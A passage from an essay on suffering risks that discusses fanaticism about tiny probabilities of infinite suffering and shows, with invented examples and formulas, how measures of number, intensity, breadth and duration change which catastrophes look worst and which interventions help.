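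This seems right about coffee, but it is less clear that it applies to creating universes, which Vinding himself takes seriously. If such an event is probable enough to count, its infinite suffering still outweighs any finite amount of suffering.

The rule also needs careful wording. Any outcome becomes extremely improbable when described in enough detail, so ignoring every improbable outcome could mean ignoring all of them. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this with a version that sets aside the worst outcomes if their combined probability is below a threshold, and does the same for the best outcomes. The outcomes set aside are used only to break ties.

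With a threshold of one in 100,000, a 0.0009% chance of endless suffering would then count for almost nothing, but a 0.0011% chance would outweigh any finite catastrophe. It is hard to see why such a small difference should matter so much. Huemer's point about accumulating risks also applies here. If 100,000 independent projects each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing endless suffering, each falls below the threshold, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5%.

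### For and against fanaticism

The case for fanaticism can be made using only finite amounts of suffering. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a devil who offers a dying person a series of trades. Applied to suffering, the series starts with one year of suffering for certain. The next prospect is ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%. Each prospect lasts ten times as long as the one before and is 99.9% as likely, so each seems worse than the last. After 50,000 steps, the person faces 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of suffering with a probability of less than one in 10²¹. If every step makes the prospect worse, and "worse than" is transitive, the final prospect is worse than the first. The person should then choose a year of certain suffering to avoid suffering that almost certainly wouldn't happen.

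Avoiding this requires either rejecting transitivity or finding a step where a slightly lower probability outweighs any increase in duration. Views that limit how bad an outcome can be do the latter. Unlike the spectrum from torture to dust specks, this series relies on probability, which has a well-understood scale with no natural boundary between high and low.

Anyone who accepts fanaticism about finite suffering can easily extend it to endless suffering. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some huge finite amount of suffering is worse than a year of certain suffering, then the same chance of endless suffering must also be worse than that year. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) presents the choice in terms of benefits, between certainly saving one life and a tiny chance of bringing about infinitely many future lives. Expected value theory favours the tiny chance.

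In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk gives an argument that doesn't require anyone to trade a small probability against a large benefit to themselves. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescuer can certainly reach the small island but has a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one, and can't try both. Suppose first that nobody knows who is where, so each of the five has a one-in-five chance of being the person on the small island. If the rescuer heads there, each person's chance of survival is 1/5, or 3/15. If the rescuer heads for the large island, it is 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15.

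Heading for the large island is therefore better for everyone. Since it shouldn't matter which people are on which island, heading there must also be better when the rescuer knows who is where. The argument works for any numbers, as long as heading for the large island saves more people in expectation. With a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it, the rescuer should abandon 1,000 people on the small island if more than a billion are on the large one. The reasoning would be the same if the volcano threatened people with an hour of agony instead of death.

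This is a strong argument against ignoring small probabilities in choices that affect many people. Even someone who ignores tiny risks to themselves would rather have the better chance of rescue. But the argument faces a problem when the number of possible victims is infinite. Kowalczyk describes two rescue plans, each with a 1/3 chance of saving one person, a 2/9 chance of saving two, a 4/27 chance of saving four, and so on. The first plan always saves people from the front of an infinite line, while the second saves a different group, further back, for each larger number. Both plans save equally many people in every case, so they seem equally good, yet the first gives everyone a better chance. The second person in line has a 2/3 chance under the first plan and only a 1/3 chance under the second.

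Fanaticism also conflicts with the very plausible principle that one gamble is worse than another if it is worse than every possible result of the other. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of 2 units of suffering, a 1/4 chance of 4 units, a 1/8 chance of 8 units, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected total, so expected suffering is infinite, although the actual amount is certain to be finite. The gamble is therefore worse than every one of its possible results. If you faced one of two such gambles, then however badly it turned out, you would be relieved not to face the other instead, although the two are equally bad. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical view, whether or not it uses expected values, violates this principle or an even more compelling one.

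Being unsure about fanaticism may not be enough to avoid it. Suppose someone is 95% confident in a view that puts a limit on how bad things can be and 5% confident in the additive formula, and takes a weighted average. Once the total suffering is large enough, the additive formula dominates the average, because only its value keeps growing. Beckstead and Thomas note that people can avoid this by following only the theory they find most likely, or by refusing to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

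In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, Schwitzgebel (2024) draws a more radical conclusion from the paradox. He thinks we can sometimes violate formal decision theory without being irrational, and that bad results count against the theory. People managed without it for almost all of history. This is a reasonable response to the devil's trades, but it gives little help in comparing s-risks, where large numbers and small probabilities are normal.

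Part of the unease about fanaticism may come from sensible doubt about the numbers. Kowalczyk imagines an expert who says that a donation has a 1-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25, which is better than saving one life for certain. But if the probability estimate could be off by just one in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so we can't tell which option is better. Such an error matters much less with endless suffering, because the expected amount is infinite whatever the true probability is, unless it could be zero.

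### Giving infinite suffering no chance at all

Some people would therefore give infinite worlds a probability of exactly zero. Expected suffering would then be infinite only if finite amounts had no upper limit, and most of the paradoxes of infinite ethics would never arise. They argue that no measurement could show that anything is infinite, because instruments have a limited range and could not, for example, distinguish very slightly curved space from flat space. Tomasik adds that physicists often use infinity for convenience, as when they treat the ocean as infinitely deep to calculate how surface waves move. He also cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who says the best computer simulations of nature need only finite resources.

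These points show that we may not need infinity to explain what we observe, but they don't show that infinity is impossible. If we can't tell slightly curved space from flat space, our observations are compatible with both. A probability of zero also can't be revised, because updating on new evidence multiplies the earlier probability, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. *On infinite ethics* makes the same objection to ruling out strange scientific hypotheses from the start.

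A finitist can reply that the idea of infinity makes no sense, rather than being merely improbable. Tomasik imagines a mathematician, Max, who tells Ursula, a finitist, to act as if he is right, because her actions would then matter infinitely more. Ursula answers that he might as well be talking about "squibberslop", which would make her actions matter even more than infinity would. Tomasik thinks this defeats Max's argument, because when two people disagree about what could exist at all, neither can win by claiming that more is at stake on their own view. But Tomasik considers an infinite universe reasonably likely, and he thinks that people who accept this possibility should take the higher stakes seriously.

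Even Ursula faces the gamble in which the suffering doubles each time its probability halves, because all its possible outcomes are finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest that options like this may be a greater challenge than infinite worlds. An upper limit on possible suffering would make every expected total finite. The physical argument that a mind can have only finitely many moments of experience might provide that limit, but someone who gives any credence to physical theories without a limit may still get an infinite expected total.

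## How the choice of measure changes which s-risks look worst

People who write about reducing s-risks rarely calculate total suffering with an explicit formula. They usually describe the size of a catastrophe by how many individuals suffer and how badly, then discuss how likely it is and whether anyone could prevent it. The factors they leave out can change which catastrophes look worst.

### How s-risk researchers describe size

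In the Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel defines s-risks as having the largest possible scope and severity. His definition does not treat duration as a separate dimension, but some of his examples depend on it. In one, from the television series *Black Mirror*, a man speeds up an uploaded human mind called Greta so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. If he waits five seconds and she endures six months, her mind runs about three million times faster than his. Her confinement lasts only five seconds by clock time, so Daniel's use of the example assumes that felt duration matters.

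The s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann emphasises the number of sufferers in his book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). According to Mat Rozas's 2023 review, Baumann thinks future suffering could be astronomical because people may settle space and may create artificial beings that can suffer. Both would increase the number of sufferers. The length of the future also matters in the book mainly because more individuals will live in it, not because anyone's suffering will last longer.

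DiGiovanni also writes mostly about large numbers of beings and intense suffering. Duration comes in through "persistent states", which are conditions of the world that last for a very long time or never end. But a persistent state could consist of many short lives. In a footnote, DiGiovanni suggests that a unit of suffering could be based on the intensity of experience or on the energy a brain uses. Under the energy unit, the same pain would, oddly, count for less if it ran on more efficient hardware.

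None of these writers discusses breadth or explains how to compare endless suffering with finite suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* starts with Pascal's argument that an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost, but its case for taking s-risks seriously relies on finite amounts of suffering. It argues that s-risks could come about in many independent ways, so the chance of at least one may be significant even if each is improbable. Daniel also says that concern about s-risks is not Pascal's wager, because it rests on scientific theories and evidence about the world.

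Rozas criticises Baumann for overlooking fanaticism. But Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at at least one in a thousand, and most people would take a risk that large seriously without being fanatics. This is a good answer for finite s-risks, but not for endless suffering, whose expected total is infinite however small the probability. Vinding's work on preventing new universes is unusual in dealing directly with infinite suffering.

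### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sets out the three types that DiGiovanni uses. Factory farming resembles an incidental s-risk because the suffering is a side effect. Baumann doesn't count it as one, though, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Future companies might train artificial minds with signals that hurt, or simulate minds that can suffer, for research or entertainment. Daniel adds that the first such minds might be "voiceless", unable to tell anyone they were suffering.

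The number of sufferers is likely to be the largest factor in incidental s-risks. Someone who needs more work done or more data has a reason to run more minds, but usually no reason to make them suffer more than the task requires. Many of these minds might be simple, with little breadth, and some might be copies of one another.

In agential s-risks, someone intends the harm, perhaps out of sadism, hatred or a wish for revenge. Intensity is likely to matter more here because the perpetrator can choose it. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that future suffering could be more intense than any possible today, since new beings might have a greater capacity for suffering and torturers might have better methods. The suffering could also last a long time if a dictator became impossible to remove.

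Baumann also includes threats made during conflicts. Someone making a threat has reason to choose whatever their opponent considers worst. An opponent who cares most about intensity might face threats of extreme torture, while one who simply adds up suffering might face threats to create enormous numbers of miserable minds.

Natural s-risks involve no agents. The usual example is wild animal suffering on many planets. The total would come mainly from the number of animals, since generation after generation would live on each planet, but it would also depend heavily on how much small animals can suffer. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than other kinds because there is no sign that life is common elsewhere and little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, he would count the resulting suffering as an incidental s-risk.

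### A trillion minds or a million

The following comparison is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. In catastrophe P, a trillion digital minds suffer at intensity 1 for a year. In catastrophe Q, a million minds suffer at intensity 1,000 for a thousand years. P could be an incidental s-risk and Q an agential one. If every mind has a breadth of 1, the additive formula gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
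P &= 10^{12} \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 10^{12} \\
Q &= 10^{6} \times 10^{3} \times 1 \times 10^{3} = 10^{12}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The two are equally bad. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest as they were:

| Change | Total for P | Total for Q | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹² | 10¹² | Equal |
| P's minds have a tenth of the breadth | 10¹¹ | 10¹² | Q, by a factor of 10 |
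| P's minds run 100 times faster, and felt duration counts | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² | P, by a factor of 100 |
| Badness is the square of felt strength | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | Q, by a factor of 1,000 |
| P's minds are exact copies, and copies add nothing | 1 | 10¹² | Q, by a factor of a trillion |
| Only suffering above intensity 100 counts | 0 | 10¹² | Q, because P counts for nothing |

In the row for the square, 1 and 1,000 are felt strengths, so a moment in Q counts a million times as much as a moment in P, instead of a thousand times.

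The result for copies assumes that Q's minds all differ. If they were also exact copies, Q would count as one mind with a total of 1,000 × 1,000 = 10⁶, which is still a million times P's total. Minds that start out identical also soon diverge if they do different work, so the assumption of exact copying fits a trillion replays of the same simulated year better than a trillion workers.

Most of the changes make Q look worse, but this depends on which changes one picks. If Q's minds had the narrower fields or P's minds had the higher intensity, P would look worse instead. The threshold also matters. Both catastrophes would count in full at a threshold of 0.5, and neither would count at all at 2,000.

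When several changes apply at once, their effects multiply. If P's minds have a tenth of the breadth but run 100 times faster, P's total is 10¹³ when felt duration counts, so P is ten times as bad as Q. Someone who adjusted only for breadth would conclude that Q is ten times as bad as P.

### Adding a mind that suffers for ever

In a third catastrophe, R, a single mind suffers at intensity 1 forever. Its total suffering grows by 1 each year and reaches 10¹² after a trillion years, about 70 times the present age of the universe. After that, it exceeds the original totals for P and Q and keeps growing. Both the additive formula and the overtaking rule therefore rank R as the worst of the three, even though its one victim suffers only mildly.

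On other measures, R hardly matters. If only suffering above intensity 100 counts, its total is zero. If the mind repeats the same year for ever and repetition adds nothing, its total is 1. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, the totals are

$$
P = 10^{12}, \qquad Q \approx 10^{11}, \qquad R = 100.
$$

P is then the worst because all its suffering comes in the first year.

R could dominate the comparison even if its suffering eventually ended. If the mind suffered for 10⁵⁰ years, about as long as Krauss and Starkman thought life might last in principle, its total would be 10⁵⁰. Even a chance of one in 10³⁰ would give an expected total of 10²⁰, a hundred million times P's total. Physical arguments against endless suffering therefore don't stop a single very long life from dominating. Preventing this would take either an argument that such long lives are even less probable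 or a rule for ignoring very small probabilities.

### Averages instead of totals

Rozas objects to measuring s-risks by total suffering because a universe full of wonderful lives would then count as a very serious s-risk if everyone had a few minutes of very mild discomfort. Baumann's definition, as Knutsson quotes it, and Daniel's both exclude this case with the word "severe". But with enough people, the additive formula would still rank this future as worse than one with a smaller population in agony.

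One alternative is to divide total suffering by the number of beings, as a reader suggests in a comment on Baumann's *S-risk FAQ*. Each mind in P has 1 unit of suffering and each mind in Q has a million, so Q is a million times as bad by this measure. Another reader replies that the average can fall when more people suffer. Adding slightly milder torture victims to a world where everyone is being tortured would lower the average, surely without making the world better. If P and Q both happened, the total would be twice that of Q alone, but the average would be about 2 instead of a million.

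The same reader also objects to totals, using a variant of the dust-speck case in which everyone who gets a pinprick otherwise lives in lifelong bliss. Few people would call that world worse than one where seven billion people are tortured, but that is partly because of the bliss, which a measure of suffering leaves out by design.

Averaging may make less difference if there are many other beings in the universe. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* argues that, under certain circumstances, a wide range of views that don't add up value have the same implications as additive ones. For example, suppose 10²⁰ other minds never suffer. P and Q then each produce an average of about 10¹² / 10²⁰ = 10⁻⁸ units per mind, so they are again almost equally bad. They differ greatly only if one averages over the victims alone.

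### How far the worst outcomes dominate

The case for working on s-risks usually includes the claim that preventing particularly bad outcomes is the most effective way to reduce expected suffering. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, lists it as one of three premises. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), he examines it mathematically. If $S(\omega)$ is the amount of suffering in a possible future $\omega$, expected suffering is

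$$
E(S) = \int_{\Omega} S(\omega)\, dP(\omega),
$$

where $\Omega$ contains all the possible futures and $P$ gives their probabilities. The premise is most plausible if the worst 1% of futures, for example, account for a large share of this expected amount. Baumann treats $S(\omega)$ as a single number and doesn't say how to calculate it from intensity, duration and the rest.

He suggests that future suffering might follow a lognormal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply together. His examples of such factors are the degree of conflict and the distribution of values in a future civilisation. The importance of the worst cases then depends on $\sigma$, the spread of the logarithm of the total. If $\sigma$ is 1, one standard deviation multiplies the total by about 2.7, and if $\sigma$ is 2, by about 7.4. The worst 1% of outcomes contain a share of expected suffering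 equal to

$$
\Phi(\sigma - 2.33),
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The factors in the additive formula also multiply, so the choice of measure affects the share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures. Suppose that number, intensity, breadth and duration vary independently between futures, each with a $\sigma$ of 1. Their squares add up, so the total $\sigma$ is √4 = 2, and the worst 1% of futures contain about 37% of expected suffering. Leaving out breadth reduces $\sigma$ to √3 and the share to about 28%. If breadth is kept but badness is the square of felt strength, a $\sigma$ of 1 for felt strength becomes a $\sigma$ of 2 for badness. The total $\sigma$ is then √7, or about 2.6, and the share rises to about 63%. Someone who thinks badness rises faster than felt strength therefore has more reason to focus on the worst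 outcomes, even if they expect the same futures as everyone else.

Baumann finds only moderate support for focusing on extremes. The largest wars account for most war casualties, but police forces don't spend all their resources on the worst crimes. He is also unsure that expected suffering differs by more than about six orders of magnitude between plausible states of a future civilisation. He recommends devoting a significant share of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

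Even a very uneven distribution of suffering may not justify concentrating on a few scenarios. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding compares future suffering with wealth in the United States, where the richest 1% owned 35% of the total in 2007. That 1% still included millions of people, who had made their money in many different industries. Vinding also mentions a large sample of American English in which 135 words account for half of the words used. If suffering had 135 similarly important sources, someone who worked on only a few of them would miss most of the problem.

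Focusing only on the worst 1% of catastrophes also requires the right measure, because the measure affects which catastrophes are included. Catastrophes like Q make up more of that 1% if badness rises steeply with intensity, while catastrophes like P make up more of it if fast minds are common and subjective duration counts.

### What each measure favours in practice

Under the additive formula, halving the number of sufferers in Q, the intensity of their suffering or its duration would remove half of the total, so the best choice is whichever is easiest to achieve. If badness is the square of felt intensity, halving the intensity removes three quarters of the total, while halving the number still removes only half. Vinding's principle of sympathy for intense suffering goes further and puts the interest in avoiding extreme suffering above everything else.

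People who hold these views have reason to keep sadistic people out of power, to argue against revenge as a goal of punishment and to prevent advanced AI systems from carrying out threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk now works mainly on worst-case risks from advanced AI. One of its two research agendas is on "safe Pareto improvements", ways of delegating decisions, for instance to AI systems, that lead to a result every party prefers to the default. DiGiovanni describes a version in which developers give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it learns to care about, so that anyone who threatened the AI would target that instead of threatening to cause suffering.

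Daniel thinks that evil intent is only a tiny part of what we should worry about, because most s-risks would result from accidents or conflicts. This judgement depends on the measure as well as on the probabilities. Suppose sadists cause Q, which is a thousand times less likely than P. On the additive formula, P then accounts for a thousand times as much expected suffering as Q. If badness is the square of felt intensity, P and Q matter equally. If only suffering above intensity 100 counts, P doesn't matter at all.

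Knutsson considers the ability to create vast numbers of new beings a basic risk factor for s-risks. He argues that if the number of beings were fixed, their lives could be horrible and very long, but there would still be relatively few cases of severe misery. This is reasonable for finite lives, but R is an exception, because one mind that suffers for ever is enough to produce an infinite total.

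Limiting numbers might mean delaying space settlement or the creation of digital minds. But DiGiovanni points out that campaigns against space settlement could cancel out other people's campaigns for it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* adds that alien civilisations might also cause s-risks, so human civilisation could reduce suffering as well as increase it. The essay tentatively concludes that, on a wide range of views, it is safest to focus on improving the quality of the future.

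Limiting duration would lead to different priorities again. Daniel imagines ensuring that a superintelligent AI shuts down by default after 1,000 years. This would make no difference to P or Q, which would be over by then, but it would reduce R's total from infinity to 1,000 units. The shutdown would therefore be extremely valuable on the additive formula and worthless to someone who counts only suffering above intensity 100.

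### Whether the measures are too uncertain to use

P's total ranges from 0 to 10¹⁴ in the table above, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The uncertainty is partly about facts, such as the breadth of a digital mind's experience, and partly about values, such as whether copies count. We may also be unable to predict which actions make s-risks less likely, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. One could conclude that comparing s-risks by size is pointless.

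But if one catastrophe involves more minds than another, all of them distinct, and their suffering is more intense, broader and longer, every measure in the table will rank it as at least as bad. The choice of measure matters only when each catastrophe is worse than the other in some respects, as with P and Q.

Some interventions also do well on every measure. Let $p_P$ and $p_Q$ be the probabilities of P and Q, and let $m_P$ and $m_Q$ be their totals on any measure that gives finite amounts. An intervention that makes each catastrophe 10% less likely changes expected suffering to

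$$
0.9\,p_P\,m_P + 0.9\,p_Q\,m_Q = 0.9\,(p_P\,m_P + p_Q\,m_Q).
$$

It reduces expected suffering by 10% whatever $m_P$ and $m_Q$ are, so we don't need to know which measure is correct. DiGiovanni suggests interventions that might work against many s-risks at once, such as promoting norms against risking immense suffering, making political institutions more stable and more open to compromise, and building up knowledge for people who will know more about the dangers than we do. Vinding favours building a movement and doing broad research on priorities, partly because the worst sources of suffering may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

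However, an intervention that does fairly well on every measure may still do worse than another on most of them. Suppose that P and Q are equally likely, and that a more targeted intervention would halve the chance of Q without affecting P. It would reduce expected suffering by 25% on the original additive totals and by about 50% if badness is the square of felt strength, compared with 10% for the broad intervention. In the table, the broad intervention does better only if P's minds run faster and felt duration counts, in which case the targeted one reduces expected suffering by 0.5%. The case for broad work is stronger if we also doubt that we can identify Q in advance or that the targeted intervention would work.

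It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention helps. DiGiovanni doubts that aligning AI with human values reliably reduces s-risks, because malevolent people could use an aligned AI too. A small error might also cause an AI trained to care about suffering to increase it. Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI, when a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them.

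Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings could also backfire. A future civilisation that valued the lives of digital minds might treat them better, which would make their suffering less intense, but it might also create many more of them. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how one weighs intensity against numbers. Preventing large-scale wars, which could increase the number of victims, the intensity of their suffering and its duration if fought with advanced technology, seems more likely to help on every measure. Knutsson and DiGiovanni both recommend reducing conflict.
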